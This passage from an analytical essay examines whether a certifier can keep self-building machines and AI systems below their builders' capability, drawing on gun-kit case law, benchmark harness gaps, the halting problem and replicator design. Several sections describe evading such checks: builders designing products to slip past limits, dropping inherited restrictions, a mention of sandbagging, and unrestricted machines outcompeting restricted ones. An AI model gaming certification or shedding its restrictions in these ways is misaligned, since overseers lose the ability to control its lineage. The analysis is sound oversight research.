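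A better rule is to let a machine change itself as long as it never exceeds its score at release. The descent argument still works, because a machine that maintains itself doesn't add a generation and its products must still rank below it. The rule is close to the Beijing red line, which forbids AI systems from improving themselves without human approval and help but doesn't forbid other changes.

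This ceiling has to cover changes from every source, including an owner who fits the missing arm. Otherwise two robots could upgrade each other without either one modifying itself or building a new machine.

### Gun kits and unfinished frames

American courts have had to decide when an incomplete object counts as a finished one. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun makers and dealers to have licences, keep records, run background checks and mark guns with serial numbers. It covers any weapon that fires, is designed to fire, or can "readily" be converted to fire. It also covers the weapon's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism.

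In 1968, making a gun at home was too expensive for most people. 3D printing and stronger plastics changed that, and companies began to sell kits of parts. Some of these companies argued that a kit was not a firearm and so needed no serial number or background check. Police and other agencies sent the federal government about 1,600 home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and over 19,000 in 2021.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded in 2022 with a rule to cover kits, as well as unfinished frames that people can readily complete. The rule excludes blocks of metal, liquid polymers and other raw materials, according to ATF's *Summary of Final Rule 2021R-05F*. ATF defines "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", but not necessarily the quickest or easiest way. It considers factors including time, expertise, equipment and the availability of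 other parts. Critics called "readily" vague. ATF (2022) replied that courts had rejected that objection in many cases, but added the exclusion for raw materials to remove any doubt.

Gun makers and hobbyists argued that the Act didn't cover kits or unfinished frames, however easy they were to finish, and a federal appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2, in *Bondi v. Vanderstok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that, to be covered, a kit must count as a "weapon" and must be able to fire, be meant to fire, or be readily convertible to fire.

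Gorsuch used starter guns to interpret the word "readily". These guns fire blanks at sporting events, but the Act explicitly treats them as weapons. A person with no special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour with everyday tools. The company Polymer80 sold a kit called "Buy Build Shoot" with every part of a pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. Since this took no more effort than converting a starter gun, the Act covered the kit. The majority reasoned similarly about a Polymer80 frame that a novice could finish in minutes by removing some plastic tabs and drilling a few holes.

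The majority did not say how incomplete a kit must be to escape the Act. Gorsuch compared the question to removing sand from a heap grain by grain, where it is hard to say when it stops being a heap. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, admitted that the line was "not entirely clear". He was partly reassured that, for most of the Act's requirements, the government can punish only people who knew they were breaking the law. Justice Sotomayor was less worried because a manufacturer in doubt can send a product to ATF and ask.

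Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that something people must convert into a frame is not yet a frame, and that Congress had written "readily be converted" into the clause on weapons but left it out of the clause on frames. He feared that under the same logic the AR-15, a popular semi-automatic rifle, would count as an illegal machine gun, because people can convert it into one with cheap pieces of metal. The majority answered that machine guns come under a different law with different wording.

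Thomas also included pictures of two unfinished receivers, neither with the key areas machined. ATF treated one as a firearm because it came with drill bits and a jig, a guide that shows where to drill. Thomas objected that separate objects can't change what a piece of metal is. The majority left this question for a later case. In a narrower dissent, Justice Alito agreed that the Act covered Polymer80's kit and frame, but wasn't convinced that two such extreme examples were enough to uphold the whole rule.

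Thomas's objection to the jig is reasonable in criminal law, where people need to know whether they may own something. It is less persuasive in certification, because a certifier wants to know how soon a product could become dangerous, and a jig makes the work quicker and easier.

The US definition may still change. ATF says that it is conducting legal reviews of its more technically challenging rules, apparently including this one.

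### One AI model, two scores

When people change an AI system after release, they often change its *harness*, the software that supplies the model with information and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, shows how much the harness can affect performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

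The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting. These are some of the results, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

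| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Suppose M were this score, and the certifier tested a builder with the Provider Adapter but its product with the Standard harness, both at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra could then release an exact copy of itself, because the builder would score 98.6 and the copy 62.7. The new owner could switch the copy to the Provider Adapter, which scores higher and is also cheaper to run.

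TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also improved when its harness changed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output, when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off. Previously the model had lost its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a gain from similar features.

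Tools can change what a model does as well. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find its way, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats the results as the performance of the model and its tools together. The model's parameters stayed the same, but it had written itself software that no certifier could have examined beforehand.

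Further training does change the parameters, and it raised the scores of some honest models in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiment.

It is debatable whether Astra gained any capability from the better harness. It may have had the ability all along and the Standard harness failed to bring it out, which would make this a problem with the test. For the lower-level rule, this matters less than how easily a user can switch to the better harness. ARC Prize will keep reporting both scores, since the Standard harness allows models to be compared on equal terms and the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own features. A certifier deciding whether to release a product needs the higher score.

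### Approving changes before or after they happen

Regulators of medical devices and AI have had to deal with products that change after approval. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. For a device that uses AI, the agency expects the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

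Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. If another company makes the change and the system remains high-risk, that company takes on the provider's legal duties.

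The two approaches overlap, because the AI Act also exempts changes that the provider specified in advance, including those in systems that continue to learn. They differ mainly in how they treat unplanned changes. The US plan lists the permitted changes, so the manufacturer knows beforehand what it may do, while the European definition requires somebody to judge the effect of each unplanned change.

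Advance approval suits the lower-level rule better than reassessment after a change. The certifier can score the product as it would be after all its planned changes and compare that score with the builder's. A later assessment might show that the product now outranks its builder, but by then the product exists and may have built other machines. Neither approach does much about an owner who ignores the law, or a machine that changes itself faster than anyone can assess it.

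### What "readily" has to specify

A product's score has to cover what the product can become with limited effort. If the certifier scored only the object as it is, a builder could get a dangerous robot approved by leaving out a fuse. Scoring everything the object could ever become would leave builders able to release almost nothing, because even a heap of scrap metal could score as high as the most dangerous robot that somebody might make from it.

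Let *B* be a budget of money and time, and let M<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*) be the highest score of anything that product *p* could become within that budget, including *p* as it is. The lower-level rule then becomes

M<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*) < M(*b*).

A budget of zero gives the original rule. Suppose that a builder scores 60 and that people could change its product as follows:

| Change | Cost | Time | Score afterwards |
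|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | None | 40 |
| Fit a second arm | $500 | 2 hours | 50 |
| Fit the arm and load new software | $5,000 | 2 days | 65 |
| Rebuild it around a better computer | $1 million | 1 year | 90 |

With a budget of $1,000 and one day, the product scores 50 and passes. With $10,000 and a week, it scores 65 and fails. The word "readily" doesn't tell the certifier which verdict is right, and a builder that knows the limit is vague can design products that fall just on the convenient side of it. (Finding every possible change is a separate problem, discussed in "Whether a certifier can work out what a design will eventually build".)

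The budget must also cover all changes since release. If it reset after each approved change, and the time limit were an hour, someone could turn a harmless robot into a dangerous one in a series of 50-minute steps.

The certifier also has to specify who does the conversion and with what tools. The Supreme Court's comparison with starter guns assumed a person with no special knowledge, using everyday tools. A product that works among other robots might be converted by one that has done the same job a thousand times and has the right jig.

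A sensible time limit would be longer than people need to notice a conversion and stop it. If inspectors visit once a week, a two-day conversion matters because it could finish between visits. The cost limit depends on whose misuse the certifier worries about, since a government can afford changes that a hobbyist can't. But no cost limit would exclude Astra's change of harness, because it saves money.

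Even with a precise budget, the answer will change over time, because conversions get easier. Few people had the means to make a gun at home in 1968, but by 2022 a beginner could finish one from a kit in 21 minutes. A certificate based on M<sub>*B*</sub> therefore needs an expiry date, even if the machine itself hasn't changed.

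## Whether a certifier can work out what a design will eventually build

To calculate M<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), the certifier has to find everything a product could become within the budget. Generation rank and the crossing-out method for groups require similar knowledge. The sixth premise of the descent argument is that the certifier can check such things for any design a builder submits. Taken literally, this premise is false, for a reason Alan Turing discovered in 1936.

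### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero eventually stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. The *halting problem* is to determine, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop. A yes-or-no problem is *decidable* if some procedure always finishes with the right answer. Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable.

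A certifier can't always find out what a program will do by running it and waiting. If the program stops, we have our answer, but while it is still running, we can't tell whether it is about to stop. Even tiny programs can run for a very long time before stopping. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape) with only six internal states. It starts with a blank tape and stops only after more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps.

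Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, gives a well-known short version of the proof:

1. Suppose that a procedure H always finishes and correctly determines whether any program *p* stops on any input *i*.
2. Use H to write a new program, Q. Given the text of a program *p*, Q runs H to find out whether *p* stops when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Q stops.
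3. Now give Q its own text. If H's answer is that Q stops, Q runs forever. If H's answer is that Q runs forever, Q stops. H is wrong in both cases, so there is no such procedure.

### A machine that builds only if a computation stops

The certifier wants to know whether a design will ever build a machine of a forbidden kind, such as a replicator. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no procedure can always determine whether a program will harm humans, and their method works equally well here. Take any program T and any input I, and design a machine that does two things:

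1. It runs T on I, without moving its arms or sending any signals.
2. If T stops, it builds a replicator from a design in its memory.

For any program T and input I, someone can design a machine that will build a replicator if T stops on I and otherwise will never build anything. If the certifier had a procedure that gave the right answer for every design, anyone could find out whether T stops on I by submitting this one. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the certifier can't have such a procedure.

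This argument is a *reduction*, because it turns every case of a problem known to be undecidable into a case of the new one. The argument also works if the replicator is replaced by a weapon, a machine that scores above 60, or any other machine. So no procedure can always determine even whether a design will ever build anything, which the certifier would need to know to calculate generation rank.

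The builder may not know the answer either. T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that there is no such number. If he was right, the machine will go on calculating harmlessly, but if he was wrong, it will eventually build a replicator, provided it has enough memory and doesn't break down. The certifier would have to settle the conjecture to be certain which will happen.

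### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain that *Rice's theorem* covers *semantic* properties, which depend only on a program's behaviour, not its text. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given semantic property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Undecidable questions include whether a program ever prints the letter X and whether an AI agent ever does something outside a permitted set of actions.

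Alfonseca and colleagues describe the theorem more loosely, as covering any property that some programs have and others lack. This is too broad, since anyone can count the characters in a program or the parts in a robot. So the certifier can choose a measure that is easy to read off the design, such as program length, which made the Slammer worm look harmless, or one that depends on what the machine will do, which no procedure can calculate for every design.

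### Viruses and self-reference

The computer scientist Fred Cohen applied a similar argument to computer viruses. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) supposes that a procedure D can tell whether any program is a virus, then describes a program that contains D and uses it to check itself. The program infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus and infects other programs if D classifies it as harmless, so D is wrong about it either way.

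Watching what programs do instead of reading them doesn't solve the problem. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form computers can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, but it does this only when given the right input, much as von Neumann's constructor copies itself only with the right tape.

A list of known viruses isn't enough to detect every virus either. Cohen describes a virus that inserts random, useless statements into each copy, and proves that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a program are equivalent. A certifier with a list of banned replicators would have the same trouble recognising an altered version of one.

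Sayama objects that self-replication plays no special part in Cohen's proof, since the same argument works for any behaviour. He proposes a closer link between self-replication and the halting problem, based on Turing's original proof, which does not include a program that does the opposite of what H predicts. A machine could try to work out whether programs stop by computing what they do. When given its own description, it would have to compute the behaviour of a machine that is computing the behaviour of the same machine, and so on forever. If we replace "compute the behaviour" with "construct", we get von Neumann's E, which builds an E, which builds an E, and so on. On this view, an organism that reproduces is a kind of never-ending attempt to solve the halting problem.

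This analogy doesn't show that replicators are especially hard to recognise. Someone watching E work sees a complete copy after one pass and doesn't need to follow later generations. The argument that matters for the certifier is the reduction from the halting problem. It applies to any kind of forbidden machine, as Cohen's argument does. The builder also doesn't need a copy of the certifier's procedure to create a hard case.

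### Lineages that a computer can't even list

A computer can list the programs that stop, even though it can't always decide whether a given program will. It runs all programs a few steps at a time and adds each one to the list when it stops. Every program that stops will eventually appear, but a program missing from the list might just need more time.

No program can even list exactly the programs in Alexander's set, whose chains of descendants all end. Alexander proves this in a footnote. Suppose a program *p* printed every program in the set and nothing else. All of *p*'s outputs would be in the set, so *p* would be too, and *p* would have to print itself. But every program in the set ranks above its outputs, so *p* would have to rank above itself.

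The same reasoning shows that a cautious certifier must fail to approve some acceptable programs. Suppose it approves programs one after another by a fixed procedure, and every program it approves is in the set. The program that prints all the approved programs is also in the set, but the certifier can never approve it.

Whether a certifier can work out what a design will eventually build depends on whether programs can go on printing forever. If every program in a lineage has to stop after finitely many outputs, and every chain ends, the lineage has only finitely many members. The certifier could then confirm that every chain ends by running every program, if it had enough time.

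### Kolmogorov complexity that nobody can prove

Suppose M is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a machine's description. A natural way to certify a product is to find a number *u* and prove that the product's complexity is at most *u* and its builder's is greater than *u*.

The first half can be easy. The certifier only needs a program no longer than *u* that prints the product's description. The second half requires a proof that no such program prints the builder's description. The mathematician Chaitin showed that this is impossible once *u* is large enough. For every formal theory of arithmetic, meaning a system of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check, there is a constant *c* such that the theory can't prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than *c*. (The theory must not prove false statements of this kind.)

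A program could go through all the proofs in the system in order, looking for one that shows some string has a complexity greater than 1,000,000 binary digits. This would mean that no program of up to 1,000,000 digits can print the string. On finding such a proof, the program would print the string and stop. If the instructions for checking proofs take 10,000 digits and the number 1,000,000 takes another 20, the program is only about 10,020 digits long, so printing the string would make the proven statement false. A system that proves only true statements therefore can't contain such a proof.

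Chaitin compared the theorem to Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words". The paradox is that this phrase names the number using only twelve words.

In this example the limit is only a little over 10,000 binary digits, or about 1,250 bytes. The Code Red worm was about three times that length. A certifier examining an entire automated factory could still be unable to prove that the factory's complexity exceeded 1,300 bytes.

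A certifier can't count on a stronger set of axioms to raise the limit by a useful amount. Raatikainen argues in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* that the constant that sets this limit does not measure a theory's strength, because it depends on how one encodes programs.

To apply the lower-level rule, a certifier needs a lower limit on the builder's level and an upper limit on the product's. Honest tests give only lower limits. If level is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the certifier can prove an upper limit for the product but not a large enough lower limit for the builder.

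Even without a proof, the certifier may have good evidence of a builder's complexity. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. If the certifier filled a builder's memory with a million digits from coin tosses, it could be almost sure that the builder's complexity was close to a million or higher.

### What the theorems leave open

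The results about halting and viruses rule out a procedure that gives the right answer about every design, however long the machine runs, but few certifiers need a procedure that general.

A certifier has to judge only the designs that builders submit, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, researchers have proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification, though no method works for every program. CSER adds that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Ordinary engineers are therefore unlikely to write one by accident, but a builder that wants to get a dangerous product approved has a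 reason to make the effort.

A deadline, such as the time limit in M<sub>*B*</sub>, also makes the problem decidable. Whether a program will *ever* order the construction of a replicator may be undecidable, but the certifier can run it for a billion steps to find out whether it does so in that time. But the certifier would have to repeat the test for every input the machine might receive, and checking ten years of operation could take ten years unless the certifier's computer is faster than the machine's.

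Real computers also have limited memory, whereas a Turing machine's tape is endless. A computer with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so the certifier could in principle work out everything it will do. But 300 bits give about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, and Slammer's code alone was 3,008 bits long. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers aim for limits of around 2<sup>80</sup>, which they consider tractable, rather than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. A machine that can build more memory for itself may exceed any limit the certifier assumes.

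Finally, people can accept some mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. Cohen was willing to flag many harmless programs, and even miss some viruses, to catch many others. In the abstract of *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), the computer scientist David Evans writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends methods that work well in practice.

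### Proof as a condition of approval

For replicators, approving a dangerous design is usually far worse than refusing a safe one. A certifier can avoid approving any dangerous design by refusing everything. It can refuse fewer safe designs, with the same protection, by approving a design only if the builder supplies a proof that it will never build a forbidden machine. A computer can check each line of such a proof, even when the proof was very hard to find.

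No theorem rules out a certifier that approves a design only when there is a proof that it will build only lower-level machines. The machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture can't be approved until its builder settles the conjecture, but nobody needs a mining robot whose behavior depends on that. The certifier also refuses Cohen's self-contradictory program, because it has no proof either. If the program then checks the verdict, finds that it was classed as a virus and infects nothing, the refusal was mistaken but did no harm.

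The main drawback of requiring a proof is that the certifier will refuse safe machines whose builders can't prove they are safe. This could include most of today's large AI systems, which people train instead of assembling from parts they understand. A capable designer can also game the requirement. If the proof has to show that a product never builds a machine with the same parts as itself, the designer can submit a machine that makes copies of itself with an extra bolt. The proof would be valid, and the certifier would approve a machine that spreads just as fast as a replicator.

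### Designs made for checking

Melo and colleagues think people should design AI systems so that proofs are possible, rather than try to prove things about an arbitrary system afterwards. They start with a finite set of components that provably have some property, and ways of combining them that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property. For example, each layer of a simple neural network does a fixed amount of calculation, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes.

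Melo and colleagues' main proposal is that AI systems should always halt. A language model may stop after a fixed number of steps, but a program that calls it in a loop can still run forever. The remedy is a counter that covers the whole system and forces it into a final state it can't leave. They compare this to biological mortality.

They acknowledge that halting does not make a system safe. It only makes other properties possible to check, and even then the check may take too long. A constructor that shuts down after a thousand operations could have built a replicator in the first hundred, and the replicator would carry on without it. So a counter on each machine doesn't limit the lineage unless its products carry one too. (See "Whether later generations inherit the restriction".)

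Another suggestion is to run a "judge" program on each output and replace any output that fails with a harmless one. For a system that always halts, this guarantees that every output passes. But if the outputs are designs for machines, the judge has to determine what those machines will build, which is the original problem. The judge can enforce a limit on parts or a list of permitted designs, but it can't correctly predict the future behaviour of every design.

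### Whether restricted machines are useful enough

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions of this kind could work for a *superintelligence*, a machine far more intelligent than any human. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. To prove that no procedure can do this in general, they assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine and takes the state of the world as its input. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think that problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change require unrestricted machines.

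CSER replies that engineers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, so a machine that solves them has no obvious need to run every possible program. This seems to be a sound reply to the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues also require their control strategy to permit everything harmless, which is a higher standard than a cautious certifier would set. But CSER does not show that anyone can build a restricted machine that does everything people would want from a superintelligence.

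The lower-level rule has an easier task, because many products have only one job. Restrictions still have a cost:

| Restriction | What it lets the certifier establish | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| The machine can make only items on a short list | Whether it can make anything forbidden, if the items are simple enough to check | New kinds of product |
| It shuts down for good after a fixed number of steps | That its own work will end | Long jobs, unless somebody replaces it |
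| It accepts no new instructions | That nobody can turn it into something else by changing its tape | Software repairs and improvements |

Cohen faced a similar choice with viruses. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), he describes a system that can only display files. It can't spread a virus because it can't modify anything. Such a system might be acceptable for reading mail but not for writing software. He concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time, and that it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

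A universal constructor that accepts any tape fails the first and third restrictions. If the certifier enforces them, builders can release specialised machines but not general-purpose constructors. Factories would lose some flexibility, but most lineages would be short, which is the rule's purpose.

### What a proof about code leaves out

A proof about a control program can reveal things that tests miss. Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory emissions tests, but nobody could have proved from their software that the emission controls stayed fully on during normal driving.

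However, the proof concerns a mathematical description of the machine, and the real machine may not match it. Sayama points out that a Turing machine can be separate from the symbols it works on, while a constructor must be made of the same kinds of parts it handles and obey the same physical laws. A loose part can jam a constructor's arm, and heat or radiation can change its memory. The proof covers only the possibilities that the description includes.

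The description must also cover the machine's surroundings. A builder might correctly prove that a robot's program will never order it to insert a fuse into another robot, but a person or a different machine could still insert the fuse. Proving that a machine will never replicate "from materials it can obtain" also requires a list of those materials, and that list can go out of date even if the machine hasn't changed since the certifier approved it.

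Proofs also need an exact definition of what the machine must not do. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that somebody can specify harm to humans precisely. Melo and colleagues assume a program that correctly judges each output, though they admit that defining this judge is the main practical difficulty. "Never supplies more than 20 newtons of force" is much easier to define than "never helps to build anything dangerous", so proofs will probably be most useful for narrow physical limits. CSER warns that a program can be predictable in principle but so complex that nobody foresees its consequences.

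If a machine builds others, the proof must also account for copying errors, because it applies to the original tape and the machine's descendants may follow an altered copy.

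## Whether later generations inherit the restriction

A test or a proof might show that one machine obeys the lower-level rule. The descent argument also depends on the machine's products, and everything they build, obeying the rule. This is the seventh premise, and a low score doesn't support it.

Suppose a builder at level 60 makes two mining robots at level 40, which the rule allows. Both robots can build more mining robots. The first robot's control program prevents it from building anything at level 40 or above, but the second robot's program has no such limit. The second robot can make another robot at level 40, which can make another, and so on forever.

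Some measures even favour the second robot. If M is the length of the control program and the restriction takes up 2,000 lines, leaving it out lowers the score by 2,000. A builder struggling to get a product under the limit could succeed by deleting the restriction.

If even one robot at level 55 lacks the restriction, its lineage need not end, and it can build robots that score above 55 if it is able to design them. The certifier therefore has to check for the restriction separately from the score, as Morosoph's requirement that products carry the same restriction implies.

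### Where a machine keeps the restriction

In von Neumann's scheme, A builds what the tape describes, B copies the tape, and C controls them both. C is an obvious place for the restriction, since it could check each design and not switch on A if the score is too high. But a new machine gets such a controller only if the tape describes one. If an engineer adds the check to a finished machine without changing the tape, the restriction will apply to that machine, but the machines it builds won't have the check.

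The restriction could instead be a line on the tape, such as "build nothing above level 39", which C reads before each job. B copies this line exactly, along with everything else on the tape, so every generation gets the same limit of 39, and a machine at level 39 can build its equal. To prevent this, either the line has to refer to the machine's own level, or something has to lower the number each time B copies the tape. The line also has no effect in a machine whose controller doesn't read it.

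Finally, the restriction could be outside the machine, for example in a lock on the only workshop where building is possible. The lock can't be lost in copying, because it isn't part of the machine. But it restricts each new machine only while that machine needs the workshop.

Where a mistake occurs also determines when the fault appears. If A makes a mistake while building the new controller, the new machine may lack the check, but its own products will have it because its tape still describes one. If B makes a mistake while copying the tape, the new machine works properly because A built it from the old tape, but the check goes missing a generation later. Testing only the new machine would miss the copying mistake, so a certifier has to compare the tapes as well.

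### Errors, choices and changes of meaning

The restriction can also be lost without a copying error, because a capable designer can write a new design that omits it. The designer may do this for ordinary reasons, such as that the check slows the product down or that the product is a drill that isn't supposed to build anything. Somebody may later connect the drill to an arm and a computer. A builder may also omit the restriction deliberately, to produce an unrestricted machine. Accurate copying doesn't help in any of these cases, because the design being copied already lacks the restriction.

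The meaning of the restriction can also change down a lineage even if its wording stays the same. "Build only machines below your own level" depends on what counts as a machine, building and a level. If the first builder measures level by performance on a set of tests, and a later one measures it by weight, the later one may build lighter machines with better computers. Each machine in the lineage could still pass an inspection that only checked for the right sentence. To prevent this, the restriction has to include the procedure for calculating M or require the machine to get the value from an outside certifier.

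### How often copying would lose it

Suppose that each replication has a probability *p* of losing the restriction, independently of the others. The chance that all of N replications preserve it is (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>.

If *p* is one in a million and there are a million replications, this is about 63%.

| Replications | Chance of a loss if *p* = 10<sup>−6</sup> | Chance of a loss if *p* = 10<sup>−9</sup> |
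|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1% |
| 1 billion | Practically certain | 63% |

The lineage that starts at level 20, with two products per machine, has 2,097,151 members, so a million replications is not many. Even if the half at level 0 really can't build anything, and losing the restriction there does no harm, the chance that at least one of the others loses it is about 65% when *p* is one in a million.

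Engineers can make *p* much smaller by having each machine carry three copies of the restriction and follow the majority. The restriction is then lost only if at least two copies fail in the same replication. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, this happens about three times in 10<sup>12</sup> replications, so the chance of losing the restriction within a million replications falls to about three in a million. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently and that the machine repairs a damaged copy before it replicates again. Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To evolve or not to evolve?*, proposed redundancy and error-correcting codes to stop replicators from evolving.

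### Why machines without the restriction take over

Even a rare loss of the restriction matters, because machines without it keep building after restricted machines stop, and so they don't stay rare.

If one machine in the tenth generation of the 2,097,151-machine lineage loses the restriction and passes on the loss, it can make two copies of itself, each of which makes two more, and so on. After 21 generations of copying, the newest generation alone has 2,097,152 members, more than the restricted lineage ever had. The restricted machines finished building 11 generations earlier. A stricter rule makes this worse because it stops the machines that obey it sooner, which gives the others a greater advantage.

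Even if a rule let machines replicate indefinitely, unrestricted machines would have an advantage if obeying the rule reduced how many offspring a machine had. Suppose the time spent on checks reduces a restricted machine's offspring from 2 to an average of 1.9. If one machine in a million is unrestricted at the start, unrestricted machines will be as numerous as restricted ones after about 270 generations.

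Morosoph's remedy of having people destroy the unrestricted robots could work if people are fast enough. When every unrestricted machine makes two more, people have to destroy over half of each generation before it builds. They also have to recognise which machines to destroy, and the survivors will tend to be those that look restricted, much as Ofria's programs evolved to pass his test without copying themselves any more slowly.

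### Replicators that can't evolve

Freitas and Merkle would prevent selection from starting by making replicators that can't survive a mutation. They explain that von Neumann wanted to know how machines could evolve to be more complicated, so he needed a constructor that was universal and could withstand some mutations. A replicator that only has to replicate doesn't need to be universal or to withstand mutations.

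They also recommend giving it a blueprint instead of a recipe. A recipe lists the steps for building a machine. Changing an early step can alter the whole body, while changing a late one may only adjust a detail, so mutations have effects of every size for evolution to select from. A blueprint lists the pieces and how they fit together, and mutations to it vary less in their effects. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, whom they quote, thinks mechanical replicators are brittle compared with organisms, and that making one able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

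Brittleness is reassuring about most mutations, but less so about one that disables the restriction. An error in a brittle machine usually breaks something the machine needs, but the machine can build perfectly well without the restriction. If the check is a separate module, an error that disables it could leave a replicator in full working order. To prevent this, designers would have to make the rest of the machine depend on the check, so that losing the check also stopped the building.

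They could do this by encrypting the instruction tape so that every part of the decoded design depends on every digit of the encrypted tape. If B miscopies a single digit, the next machine to decode the tape gets nonsense and can't build from it. The type of encryption matters, because with some common methods a single wrong digit on the encrypted tape changes only one digit of the design.

Encryption of this kind stops almost all inherited copying errors. It doesn't stop a mistake that A makes while reading a correctly decoded design, though that mistake affects only one machine unless it also changes what goes onto the next tape. Nor does it stop a builder that has the keys, since the builder can decode the tape, delete the restriction and encrypt the result. If people keep the key and send it for each job, they can refuse, but the safeguard is then an outside supply and not something the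 machine inherits. (See "Defences against gaming the rule".)

### A counter that gets shorter

Each time a human cell divides, its telomeres, the stretches of repetitive DNA that protect the ends of its chromosomes, shorten by 50 to 200 base pairs. The cell stops dividing when they become too short, so this limit doesn't depend on copying a rule correctly.

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a similar counter for machines that would build industry on the Moon and eventually explore the galaxy. The machine stores its instructions in small magnetic rings, one binary digit per ring, and the memory has a tail of blank rings. A round of replication has four stages:

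1. The parent removes one blank ring from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets the number of offspring for the round, normally two.
3. The parent builds each offspring's blank memory, with the same shortened tail.
4. The parent copies its instructions into that memory.

The parent's tail has to shrink as well because the parent, unlike a dividing cell, still exists after reproducing. Otherwise a parent with 13 rings could make any number of offspring with 12. Ellery prefers removing a ring to lowering a number in software because removing a ring is the more robust method.

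With two offspring per round, the population triples, since the parents keep building too. A tail of 13 rings therefore allows 3<sup>13</sup> = 1,594,323 machines. With one offspring per round, the population doubles and reaches a similar size after 20 or 21 rounds.

Ellery describes a simpler version in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*. The copier always misses the ring it starts on, so each copy is one ring shorter than its original. The first rings lost come from a blank tail that contains nothing important. Once the tail is gone, further copying would start to remove real instructions.

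If M is the length of the tail, the counter enforces the lower-level rule automatically and solves the problem of B copying a limit unchanged. But the machines' other abilities don't decline as the tail shortens, so the last generation can do everything the first could except replicate.

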